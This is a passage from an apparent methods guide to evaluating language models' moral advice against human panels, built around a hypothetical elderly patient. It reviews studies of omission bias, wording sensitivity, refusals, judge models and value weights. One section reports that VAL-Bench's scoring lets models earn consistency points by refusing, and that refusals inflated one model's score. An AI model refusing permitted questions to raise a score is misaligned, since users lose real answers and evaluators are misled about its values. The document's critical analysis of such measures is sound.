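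### Saying no and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, favouring inaction over action more often. Cheung and colleagues found the models' stronger omission bias again in a second study with 490 people. They also found that, unlike people, the models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when rephrasing the question reversed what "no" meant.

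GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 are now old, so the gap between current models and people may be larger or smaller. *OMIT the Action* (2026) continues this work with models from several developers and looks for ways to reduce the bias.

A tendency to say "no" is easy to detect. If the assistant answers "no" both to "Should Mrs Hale stay at home?" and to "Should Mrs Hale move to the care home?", the wording determines its advice. Asking "Should she stay or move?" avoids the problem.

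Omission bias is harder to separate from values because staying at home is also the option that changes nothing. An assistant biased towards inaction will therefore appear to value autonomy. The evaluator can tell the two apart with a mirrored case in which Mrs Hale already lives in the care home, wants to go back to her house, and faces the same risks there.

Suppose the nurses support her wish 70% of the time in both versions. The assistant supports it 80% of the time when she wants to stay at home but only 55% when she wants to return there. In log-odds, these are 1.39 and 0.20. If a bias towards inaction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds in the first case and subtracts it in the second, that amount is half the difference, or 0.59. The average of the two log-odds, 0.79, corresponds to 69%. So without that bias, the assistant would support her wish about as often as the nurses do, though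 the original case alone would have suggested that it gave autonomy more weight than they did.

### Retelling the story and adding facts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a language model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict. Trivial edits, such as changing the time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range of ordinary variation. Retelling the story from another point of view, or in a more neutral first person, changed 24.3%.

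One post resembles Mrs Hale's case. A man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gave her severe anxiety. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the post ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong, three models blamed him, and one wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. The new ending reveals something about his attitude but doesn't change what he did or how the tea might affect her.

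The nurses probably read about the patient in the third person ("an 83-year-old woman who lives alone"), whereas someone using the assistant will write in the first person ("I fell twice last winter"). An evaluator should test the assistant with both wordings.

Other additions ought to change people's answers, and a researcher can then check whether the model's answers change in the same way. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others, and added an explicit benefit, a vivid description of suffering, or a close relationship with the person who needed help. It tested 22 models on the full set and 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People's willingness to break the rule rose by 12 percentage points for the close relationship, 10.5 points for the vivid description and 8 points for the explicit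 benefit. For most models, the explicit benefit had the largest effect.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't reliably shift their answers as people did when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o-mini gave the same kind of answer as people on 65% of the originals, and the correlations between its shifts and theirs ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. A much smaller model agreed on only 35%, but its correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, these correlations are imprecise, and a measured 0.4 is compatible with anything from about 0 to 0.7. Still, an assistant that matches the nurses on Mrs Hale's original case may not match them on the version with her night on the floor, so the evaluator needs both.

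### Temperature and repeated answers

Software builds a language model's reply one word at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks each word. At a temperature of 1, it picks according to the model's probabilities for the next word. Lower temperatures favour the most likely word, and at 0 the software always picks it.

Temperature divides the log-odds of a one-word answer. An assistant that says "stay" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 would say it 89% of the time at 0.4 and every time at 0. A low temperature makes the assistant look more decisive without changing its exchange rate. At 0, the evaluator can't distinguish a preference of 51% from one of 99%. Longer replies have no such simple formula, because temperature affects every word. The evaluator should use the deployed assistant's temperature.

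Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of certainty than they appear. A model that chooses an answer 74% of the time still has a 5% chance of choosing it ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰). Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 answers to each dilemma, repeating each combination of three phrasings and two orders ten times. Comparing answers within and between these combinations also shows whether they vary by chance or because of the prompt.

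### Refusals

Researchers often discard refusals. Oh and Demberg did so, following Takemoto, and lost about 20% of the answers even with the original labels. Discarding refusals skews the results unless the model refuses equally often whichever option it would have chosen. For example, an assistant might decline mainly when Mrs Hale is in most danger, and the remaining answers would then make it look less cautious than it is.

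Another approach is to ask again when the model refuses. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed refusals with a standard request to choose one of the options. The evaluator should mark answers obtained this way, because the model gave them under a different instruction.

Jaipersaud and Creager avoid both problems by separating how often a model reaches a decision from what it decides. Suppose the assistant recommends staying in 42 of 100 replies, moving in 18, and makes no recommendation in 40. It decides 60% of the time, and 70% of those decisions are for staying, the same share as among the nurses. Reporting only the 42% would make the assistant look less favourable to staying than the nurses are.

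Scoring rules can also reward refusals. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt might ask a model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other might ask why it believes that they benefit poor countries. A language model scores how far the two replies agree, from 0 to 100. But a pair automatically receives 100 if the model refuses both prompts and 50 if it refuses one, so a model could get a perfect score without expressing any values.

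The scoring rule and the published refusal rates show how much refusals contributed.

| Model | Consistency score | Points from refusals | Average on pairs with no refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.4 | 7.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1 | 24.5 |

Refusals raised Llama 4 Scout's score by about four points and accounted for nearly half of Claude Haiku 3.5's. But the gap between the Claude models and GPT-4o is just as large on the pairs they answered, so refusals explain less of it than Gupta and colleagues suggest. Other kinds of non-answer may explain more. In 15% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 replied both times that it had too little information, which the judge could count as agreement. The prompts also assign beliefs to the model, so a low score may reflect instruction-following more than unstable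 values.

### Turning replies into decisions

Evaluators usually have another language model, called a judge, read the free-text replies. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, by having three students score 150 of the replies it had scored. The average correlation for how strongly a reply expressed a value was 0.748 between GPT-4o and a student and 0.760 between two students. For whether the reply supported or criticised the value, the correlations were 0.735 and 0.763. GPT-4o's scores therefore agreed with a student's about as closely as the students' scores agreed with one another.

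Correlation misses some errors, however, such as a judge scoring every reply one point too high. In VAL-Bench's checks, pairs of replies written to agree got an average score of 99 from people and 81.5 from the judge. Pairs written to contradict each other averaged 3 from people and 8 from the judge. This judge therefore makes consistent models look less consistent than they are, and inconsistent models look slightly more consistent.

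A second language model is a poor substitute for people in these checks. GPT-4o's scores correlated more strongly with those of another model (0.804) than with those of the students, perhaps because the two models make similar mistakes.

The judge for Mrs Hale's assistant has to decide whether a reply recommends staying, moving or neither, and its accuracy at scoring values doesn't show that it can do this. Two people should sort a sample of the replies in the same way. The evaluator can then compare how often they agree with each other with how often the judge agrees with them. If the two people can't agree on what a reply recommends, Mrs Hale may not be able to tell either.

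### Checking that weights could exist

Suppose that when equal amounts are at stake, the assistant puts autonomy above wellbeing, wellbeing above family harmony, and family harmony above autonomy. No weights can describe these choices, because autonomy's weight would have to be greater than itself. Software that fits weights to the choices would still return three, probably close to equal, and the evaluator might conclude that the assistant cares about all three values equally.

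Choices that avoid such cycles are transitive. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the transitivity of five models' choices: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They gave each model seven one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. Each description violated a different principle, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical wellbeing. They repeated this at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need repeated samples.

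| Test | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single ranking | In every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked wrong at least 50% of the time. | 36 of 60 |
| Firm single ranking | In every pair, it does so at least 90% of the time. | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | The percentages could come from a model that switches between several rankings, each free of cycles. | 13 of 60 |

A model that behaves like a panel can pass the mixture test. The three nurses whose majorities formed a cycle would pass, because each nurse's own ranking was consistent. A model that always picked A over B and B over C but split evenly between A and C would fail, because every ranking that fits the first two choices puts A above C. The logit model is a special case of a mixture of rankings, so at most 13 of the 60 sets could fit it exactly.

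The 60% pass rate for a single ranking is good for such a strict test. One cycle among the 35 possible trios fails a set, and a model that answered at random would pass only about once in 400 attempts. The effect of order is more worrying, because swapping the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results still changed in three of six.

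When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over severity and order, these differences were hidden. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier study had ranked these two the same way. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call them an artefact. That may be too harsh, since averaging over cases is also a legitimate way to find a general tendency. An evaluator can test whether the tendency is real by fitting weights to half of the cases and predicting the answers to the other half.

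The descriptions may partly explain the ranking, because human raters considered the physical harms more severe than the disloyal acts at every level. The models also had to answer immediately, without the written reasoning that many current systems produce first. Reasoning may help, but the reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19% of their verdicts when the prompt changed.

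### A minimal protocol

An evaluator testing Mrs Hale's assistant could do the following:

1. Use the deployed system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting, and record the model version and date.
2. Present the panel's fifty cases as forced choices, with both descriptions of the risk, both orders of the options and five repeats of each combination. This gives 20 answers per case and 1,000 in total.
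3. Send each case ten more times as a message from the person concerned, with no instruction to choose. Have some panel members reply to a few of these messages too.
4. Write mirrored versions of ten cases, so that the option that changes nothing favours the other value, and give them to both the panel and the assistant.
5. Count refusals and non-committal replies as a separate outcome. Report how often the assistant makes a recommendation, and how its recommendations divide.
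6. Have two people sort 100 of the free replies independently. Use an automated judge for the rest only if it agrees with each of them about as often as they agree with each other.
7. Look for cycles among the values, then estimate the exchange rate separately for each order and each description of the risk. If it is 1.2 when "stay" comes first and 2.6 when "move" does, report both figures.

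## Comparing answers case by case

In the milder version of Mrs Hale's case, 70 of the hundred nurses told her to stay and 30 told her to move. An evaluator can score the assistant on this case by asking how often its answer matches that of a nurse picked at random. If p is the share of nurses who say "stay" and m is the share of the assistant's answers that do, then

agreement = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

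Two nurses picked at random agree 58% of the time. The more decisive assistant from the earlier example, which had the same exchange rate as the nurses, recommended staying 93% of the time. It agrees with a random nurse 67% of the time, which is more often than the nurses agree with one another.

The evaluator can also compare how the two sets of answers divide. The simplest measure is the distributional gap, the absolute difference between m and p, which is zero for a perfect distributional match. The table shows both measures for four possible assistants, along with how often each assistant gives the majority answer.

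| How often the assistant says "stay" | Agreement with a random nurse | Match with the majority answer | Distributional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 93% | 67% | 93% | 23 points |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20 points |

If more than half of the nurses say "stay", the assistant gets its highest agreement by saying "stay" every time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove the general result in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*: if a score counts matches with people's answers, the best possible system always predicts the majority vote. Scoring above human–human agreement therefore doesn't show better judgement, because a system can do it just by knowing which answer is more popular. A thoughtful nurse in the minority would score only 30%.

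The distributional gap rewards an assistant for reproducing the split in people's answers. An assistant that answers by tossing a coin can therefore have a smaller gap than one that always gives the majority answer, even though its advice would be useless.

A gap also doesn't show that the assistant has different priorities. This assistant has the same exchange rate as the nurses, yet it leans 23 points further towards staying in the milder case and 10 points further towards moving in the harsher one (35% for staying, against the nurses' 45%). An evaluator should keep the sign of each difference. If the differences always favour autonomy, the assistant probably gives it more weight than the nurses do. It is probably only more decisive if it always favours the nurses' majority choice more strongly than they do.

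Chance also produces gaps. Suppose the assistant really says "stay" 70% of the time, and the evaluator compares 20 of its answers with the hundred nurses'. The measured gap will still be about 9 points on average. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the human distribution is itself an estimate.

### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the highest score a system could reach on a measure, given how much the people in the reference disagree. For agreement with a random nurse, the ceiling is 70% in the milder case and 55% in the harsher one, or 62.5% over both cases. The assistant scores 59% over both, and two random nurses agree 54% of the time. The assistant's score would look poor if reported alone, and better than a nurse's if compared only with the 54%.

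An evaluator can estimate the ceiling by leaving one person out:

1. Set one nurse's answers aside.
2. Find the majority answer among the remaining nurses for each case.
3. Count how often the nurse who was left out gave that answer.
4. Repeat this for every nurse and average the results.

In the milder case, the 70 nurses who said "stay" match the majority of the others and the 30 who said "move" don't, so the result is 70%. This is both the highest score a system can get when it tries to match individual nurses and the average nurse's score against the majority. It is therefore the right comparison for both the assistant's 67% agreement with individuals and its 93% match with the majority.

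This ceiling applies to an assistant that doesn't know whose answer it has to match. An assistant that knew how Lewis weighs the values could predict his answers more accurately, up to the limit set by how consistently he answers the same cases when retested.

Leaving the person out of the majority matters most in small panels, where each vote helps to decide it. Machidon and colleagues report that three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority of three annotators on 88% to 89% of items, and that pairs of annotators agreed 88% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a majority and the second measures agreement with one other person. If pairs agreed 88% of the time, annotators must have matched the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own votes counted towards it. Assuming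 that the models sided with the majority on at least half of the split items, they must have agreed with a single annotator between 83% and 89% of the time, which is at best about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can appear to agree more closely with people when its scores are compared with their mean score, which contains less noise than one person's scores. Five language models and three people scored answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On the one criterion that anyone could check objectively, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.519 with the mean of the three people's scores, but 0.418 with individual people's scores. The correlation between two people's scores was 0.474, so the models appeared to do better than a person only when they were compared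 with the mean.

A fair comparison gives the model and the person the same target. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) did this for labelling people's stances in a discussion. For 40 statements and four raters, it left out each rater in turn and compared both that rater and a language model with the average of the other three. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 comparisons, the person in 10, and 114 were ties. The paper concludes that the model tracks the central tendency of human judgements at least as well as an individual rater does. That conclusion is sound, but we would expect the same result from any system that reliably gives typical answers.

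Calderon and colleagues turn the same comparison into a formal test. For each annotator, they calculate how often the model agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that annotator does, and how often the annotator agrees with them at least as well as the model does. The model beats the annotator if its rate is significantly higher, after an allowance in its favour because it costs less to use. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases.

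Calderon and colleagues designed the test to decide whether a model can replace people who label data. An assistant that passed it on Mrs Hale's cases could probably stand in for a nurse in predicting what most of the panel would say, but that would not make it a good adviser. It would rarely pass on the hardest cases, because when the other panel members disagree sharply, it is difficult to establish whether the assistant or the nurse is closer to them.

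### Reporting scores by level of consensus

When most test cases are easy, an overall agreement score can hide serious differences on the hard ones. Suppose an evaluator uses 80 cases on which 95% of nurses agree and 20 on which they split 60 to 40. One assistant gives the majority answer every time, so it agrees with a random nurse 88% of the time. Another gives the majority answer in the 80 easy cases but the minority answer in the 20 hard ones, and scores 84%. The two assistants give opposite advice on every real value conflict, but their scores differ by only four points. The evaluator should report results separately for cases with strong, moderate and weak consensus.

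#### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of breakdown with the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. In one post, the narrator had refused to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset also has 51,776 judgements from commenters, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgement consists of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a reason. Russo and colleagues asked each model for as many judgements as people had given.

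The average distributional gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. A mixture of answers from all the models had the lowest average gap, 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender didn't improve on the GPT models' results.

These averages are not very informative by themselves. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly across five levels of consensus, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so the average majority was about 75%. A system that always gave the majority verdict and a system that decided by coin toss would therefore both have an average gap of about 0.25, the same as the GPT models.

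Grouping the dilemmas by how much commenters agreed separates these possibilities. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models had a gap of about 0.34, compared with roughly 0.45 for always giving the majority verdict and 0.05 for tossing a coin. If commenters split evenly, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gave one verdict 84% of the time. Chance explains only part of this gap, since comparing 32 answers from the model with 32 from commenters would produce a gap of about 0.10 even if both had the same underlying distribution. When at least 90% of commenters agreed, the models came much closer to the human distribution.

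At a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini must have chosen the minority verdict fairly often, which explains some of the gap. Its average gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34, but would have been about 0.25 if its nearly constant answers had always matched the majority verdict.

Russo and colleagues also compared the values in the models' and people's reasons, which they sorted into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2%. Nine values were in both top tens.

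Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the values mentioned in the models' reasons and 5.5% of those in people's. Wellbeing was also more common in the models' reasons (10.9% against 2.2%). The models concentrated on a few familiar values, and these figures don't show that they would put Mrs Hale's autonomy above her wellbeing. The difference in diversity is smaller within a single dilemma. On a scale where 1 means that all values appear equally often, people scored 0.57 and models 0.46. Some difference is natural, since dozens of people with different lives wrote the human reasons.

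The human judgements came from people who chose to comment on a forum, where they could read one another's comments first. The dataset is also a small and unusual part of the forum. To reduce the risk that models had memorised the discussions, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and kept only the 7.2% that it never identified as coming from the forum. The models therefore judged rewritten versions of the posts that the commenters had judged.

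In the version published in March 2026, Russo and colleagues add a check of the rewriting. One group of people read the original posts and another read the rewritten ones, and their answers to questions about the main facts agreed 86% to 92% of the time. This suggests that the rewriting preserved the main facts, but it doesn't show that people would have reached the same verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a post can change models' verdicts, and it might change people's too. The two versions of Russo and colleagues' paper also contradict each other about whether 63% of the judgements supported or opposed the narrator.

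#### Newer models

Russo and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a larger study of more recent models, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They wrote 2,262 situations in which someone asks for advice about two possible actions, and had ten people choose the better action in each. Twenty-five models were then told to commit to one action and answered each question 20 times in their own words.

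Even when people split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. When Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% of the answers agreed on average, however divided people were. Someone who asked a different assistant for a second opinion would therefore often get the same advice.

The strongest models' answers also went against a clear human consensus in as many as 15% to 20% of cases. In one case, a person had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged the case said to wait, but Grok 4's answer was to book. Small models often did little better than chance when 80% to 90% of people agreed.

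Some of those cases may have been less clear than they seemed. If a population is evenly divided, at least eight people in a random sample of ten will still agree about 11% of the time. An evaluator who groups cases by consensus needs enough people per case to avoid mistaking divided cases for clear ones. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the Iceland example, where everyone agreed.

Newer training methods could make models more one-sided, so an evaluator should not assume that the gap will close as models improve. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared 60 combinations of models and methods on three tasks. Reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers made models worse at predicting how people would disagree, while asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step made them better. Sauter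 and Schirmer found that most developers' newer models kept to moral rules more firmly in ambiguous dilemmas than their older ones.

### The same answer on different grounds

Machidon and colleagues asked people and models to choose their reasons from the same lists, and showed that the two can give the same answer for different reasons. The clearest difference was in items about excuses. In one, a driver asked to pay at a toll booth says they don't have to because they stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

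On the items about excuses, annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). Keeping promises was the principle annotators named most often for these judgements (27% of those named), and the models cited it much less. On everyday wrongdoing, both groups cited harm most often, but the leading models cited respect more than annotators did (26% against 18%) and honesty less.

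People also disagree with one another about reasons, so this comparison needs a human benchmark too. When an action was wrong, an annotator's list of principles overlapped with a model's by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.42 between two annotators. On all four measures of stated grounds, human–model agreement was 83% to 89% of human–human agreement. So a model's reasons differed from a person's only somewhat more than another person's did, although the human–model figures include some weaker models.

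The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence than their size. If models differed from people only as much as people differ from one another, their reasons would not lean so regularly towards general wrongness and away from promises. The leading models also agreed closely with one another about principles, with an overlap of 0.69.

Such differences could matter when a case changes. Suppose Mrs Hale's daughter once promised never to put her in a home, and many nurses say "stay" because of that promise. The assistant also says "stay", but cites respect for Mrs Hale's wishes. If Mrs Hale then releases her daughter from the promise but still wants to stay, some nurses may change their advice. The assistant will not, if its stated reason is the real one.

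Machidon and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of what caused its answer. A model might choose "respect" from a list because the word often appears in moral explanations. People's explanations can also be unreliable. An evaluator can test a stated reason, whether from a person or a model, by changing the case. If the assistant gives the promise as its reason for recommending staying, removing the promise should make that recommendation less common. If the recommendation is just as common without the promise, the promise probably wasn't the reason.

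A missing reason is even weaker evidence, because models can leave out many considerations that they are able to identify when asked. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed a benchmark in which philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each dilemma should mention. When three leading models discussed the dilemmas freely, they covered only 68% to 72% of this content, weighted by importance. When asked to write such a list themselves, as the philosophers had, they covered 84% to 89%.

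This doesn't explain away the differences that Machidon and colleagues found, because their annotators and models had the same task and the same lists. It also isn't much evidence of how models weigh considerations. Small, older models such as Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% to 86% of the content in their lists, nearly as much as the leading models. That suggests either that listing considerations is easy or that the automated judge was lenient in recognising them.

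### Should one assistant reproduce the split?

Researchers disagree about whether a model ought to divide its answers as people do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes this as one possible goal, in which the model is as likely to give each response to a prompt as a chosen population is. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adopts the goal but accepts that other goals may be equally valuable in other settings. Taubenfeld and colleagues use the split in people's answers only as a diagnostic. They don't argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's answers, and they leave open what the ideal behaviour is.

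The main argument for reproducing the split is that one assistant may advise a great many people. If 10,000 people in Mrs Hale's position each asked a nurse, about 3,000 would hear that they should move, but none would if they all asked an assistant that always gives the majority answer. They would no longer hear a view that many experienced nurses hold, and another assistant might not offer it either. Matching the split is also clearly the right goal for some uses, such as simulating how a population would answer a survey.

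The objections are stronger for personal advice. An assistant that copied the nurses' split would tell one person to move and another in identical circumstances to stay, purely by chance. When one of the 30 nurses tells Mrs Hale to move, she can ask why and learn something about her own situation. The assistant would give her reasons too, but it would find them after it had chosen its answer.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* adds that a model of this kind would express common but harmful views in proportion to their popularity, and that someone would have to choose which population it should match. Copying the split would also copy people's mistakes along with their values. For example, the nurses' 70% became 76% after the earlier correction for inconsistent answers, so an assistant that aimed for 70% would reproduce the effect of those inconsistencies.

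*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that varied answers are not necessarily a sign of pluralism. They may come from uncertainty that doesn't correspond to any position people hold. And a one-sided set of answers is appropriate when nearly everyone agrees.

Developers can bring a model's answers closer to the human split. Before each judgement, Russo and colleagues gave the model a few values drawn at random from those that people often cited on the same topic. The average gap between the model and people fell from 22 points to 8. On the most divided dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5. With 32 answers on each side, chance alone should leave a larger gap than that, so the result needs an independent check. The values also came from the same commenters whose verdicts were the reference, and the method may work less well on new dilemmas.

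But most people read only one reply, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge, so they would not see the variety. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes two other goals that suit advice better. One is to present the range of positions people hold, and the other is to answer faithfully from a perspective the user specifies. The assistant could tell Mrs Hale that most nurses would support her staying, that about three in ten would advise her to move, and why each group thinks so. It could then ask how she feels about the risk of another night on the floor.

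A forced-choice score would count that reply as a failure to answer. To give it credit, an evaluator would have to check whether it includes the panel's main positions and reasons and accurately describes how much support each position had. If the assistant goes on to recommend staying, the distributional gap is still worth reporting, because it shows how much more often people in Mrs Hale's position get that advice from the assistant than from nurses.

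## Comparing the model's weights with people's weights

Fitted weights condense a list of fifty gaps between an assistant's answers and the nurses' answers into a few numbers. They can show whether a single difference in priorities explains all the gaps, which the list alone doesn't, and they also predict the answers to new cases. If the assistant's exchange rate is 1.2 and the nurses' is 1.81, they will tend to give different advice whenever staying at home would reduce Mrs Hale's wellbeing by between 1.2 and 1.81 units for each unit of autonomy it gives her. To report such a difference, an evaluator has to measure how far apart the two sets of weights are and decide what distance is too large.

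### Distances to the Moral Machine's results

An early attempt used the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. In 2023 Takemoto gave each of four language models up to 50,000 of them and calculated the same nine average effects that the original researchers had reported for people. The Euclidean distance between a model's effects and people's is the square root of the sum of the nine squared differences, so it is zero if all nine effects are identical. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people, and Google's PaLM 2 was furthest away.

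bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. The table shows six of the nine effects for people and for GPT-4, rounded. An effect of 1 would mean that the attribute always decided who lived.

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| More people over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
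| Those obeying the law | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These six effects alone put GPT-4 about 0.8 away from people. In five of them, its preference is in the same direction as people's but stronger. Decisiveness probably doesn't fully explain this, because it should enlarge the smaller effects by similar factors, but GPT-4's preference for people who obey the law is about twice as strong as people's, and its preference for pedestrians is about five times as strong.

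A large distance between the model's weights and people's can also come from misreading the question. PaLM 2 chose to save the smaller group slightly more often than the larger one. When Takemoto asked for reasons, it often gave the false reason that its choice would cause fewer deaths. An evaluator who looked only at its choices would have attributed an unusual value to the model, when it had probably made a mistake about the facts.

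Among the open models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested, larger ones tended to be closer to people. Updates didn't reliably bring models closer. Claude Sonnet moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku moved further away. Early releases of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and a later release favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). People are close to neutral (0.1), so all these releases were far from people on this effect, and you couldn't tell from the distance alone that the preference had reversed. Oh and Demberg found that new option labels could reverse a small model's preferences, which is another reason for caution. All these models are now old, but researchers still summarise comparisons of values with a single distance.

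### VALUEPRISM's panel and models

The most detailed comparison of weights in medicine is VALUEPRISM. Chandak and colleagues had 25 US-based physicians answer each of the fifty dilemmas once, and put each dilemma ten times to each of twelve models in January 2026. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and were told the survey would take about half an hour, or 36 seconds per dilemma. The models were instructed to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient. They replied in free text, and another model extracted the decision from each reply.

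The physicians disagreed a great deal, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.244. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option got more than 70% of the votes. Pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82% of the cases. Pairs of models, compared by each model's more common answer, agreed on 60% to 92%. Agreement between a model and a physician ranged from 28% to 76%, and in the pair that agreed least, the model gave the opposite advice to the physician in 36 of the 50 cases.

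The median model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The models' answers didn't vary more where physicians were divided. Chandak and colleagues checked this with an earlier panel of 20 physicians, and none of the twelve correlations, which ranged from −0.18 to 0.20, was significant.

Chandak and colleagues also reworded the cases for three models to see whether this consistency depended on particular phrases. The models departed from their usual answer less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when they were given the original text again. When the rewording reversed a consideration, for example by having the patient prefer the other treatment, they did so 23% of the time. The models were therefore responding to the content of the cases more than to the wording. Most answers stayed the same even after a reversal, perhaps because other considerations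 in the case still supported them.

Chandak and colleagues then fitted weights to each model's answers, each physician's answers and the pooled votes of all the physicians, and converted the weights into shares. The table gives the shares as rounded percentages, and each model's distance from the physicians' pooled profile. The last column shows how often physicians were at least as far from their colleagues as the model was from the pooled profile.

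| | Autonomy | Doing good | Avoiding harm | Justice | Distance | Physicians at least as far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44 | 29 | 15 | 13 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 36 | 22 | 11 | 0.016 | 93% |
| Mistral Large | 22 | 33 | 21 | 24 | 0.043 | 62% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 0.093 | 19% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 46 | 16 | 26 | 0.094 | 19% |
| Ernie 4.5 VL | 17 | 27 | 16 | 40 | 0.095 | 18% |
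| GLM 4.6 | 11 | 52 | 15 | 22 | 0.108 | 14% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 19 | 67 | 6 | 8 | 0.109 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 | 22 | 53 | 5 | 0.128 | 9.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 7 | 59 | 17 | 18 | 0.149 | 4.5% |
| Sonar Pro | 13 | 16 | 32 | 39 | 0.150 | 4.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8 | 43 | 9 | 40 | 0.167 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 14 | 0.176 | 0.5% |

The distance between two profiles is their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of their average minus the mean of their individual entropies. It is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with nothing in common. Dana's shares are 60/40 and Lewis's are 40/60. Their average is 50/50, which has an entropy of 1, and each nurse's profile has an entropy of 0.971, so the distance is 0.029. For the two camps, with shares of 75/25 and 25/75, it is 0.189.

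None of the twelve models gave autonomy the largest share, and six gave it the smallest. Twelve of the 25 physicians gave it the largest share, and none gave it the smallest. The conversion formula exaggerates the priorities of decisive respondents, which affects the sizes of the shares but not their order.

### Inside or outside the physicians' range

To judge whether a distance is large, Chandak and colleagues compared it with how far individual physicians are from the rest of the panel. In 10,000 random resamples of the panel, they left out each physician in turn and measured that physician's distance from a pooled profile fitted to the others' votes. These distances, which form the panel's reference range, averaged 0.063, and 95% were below 0.147.

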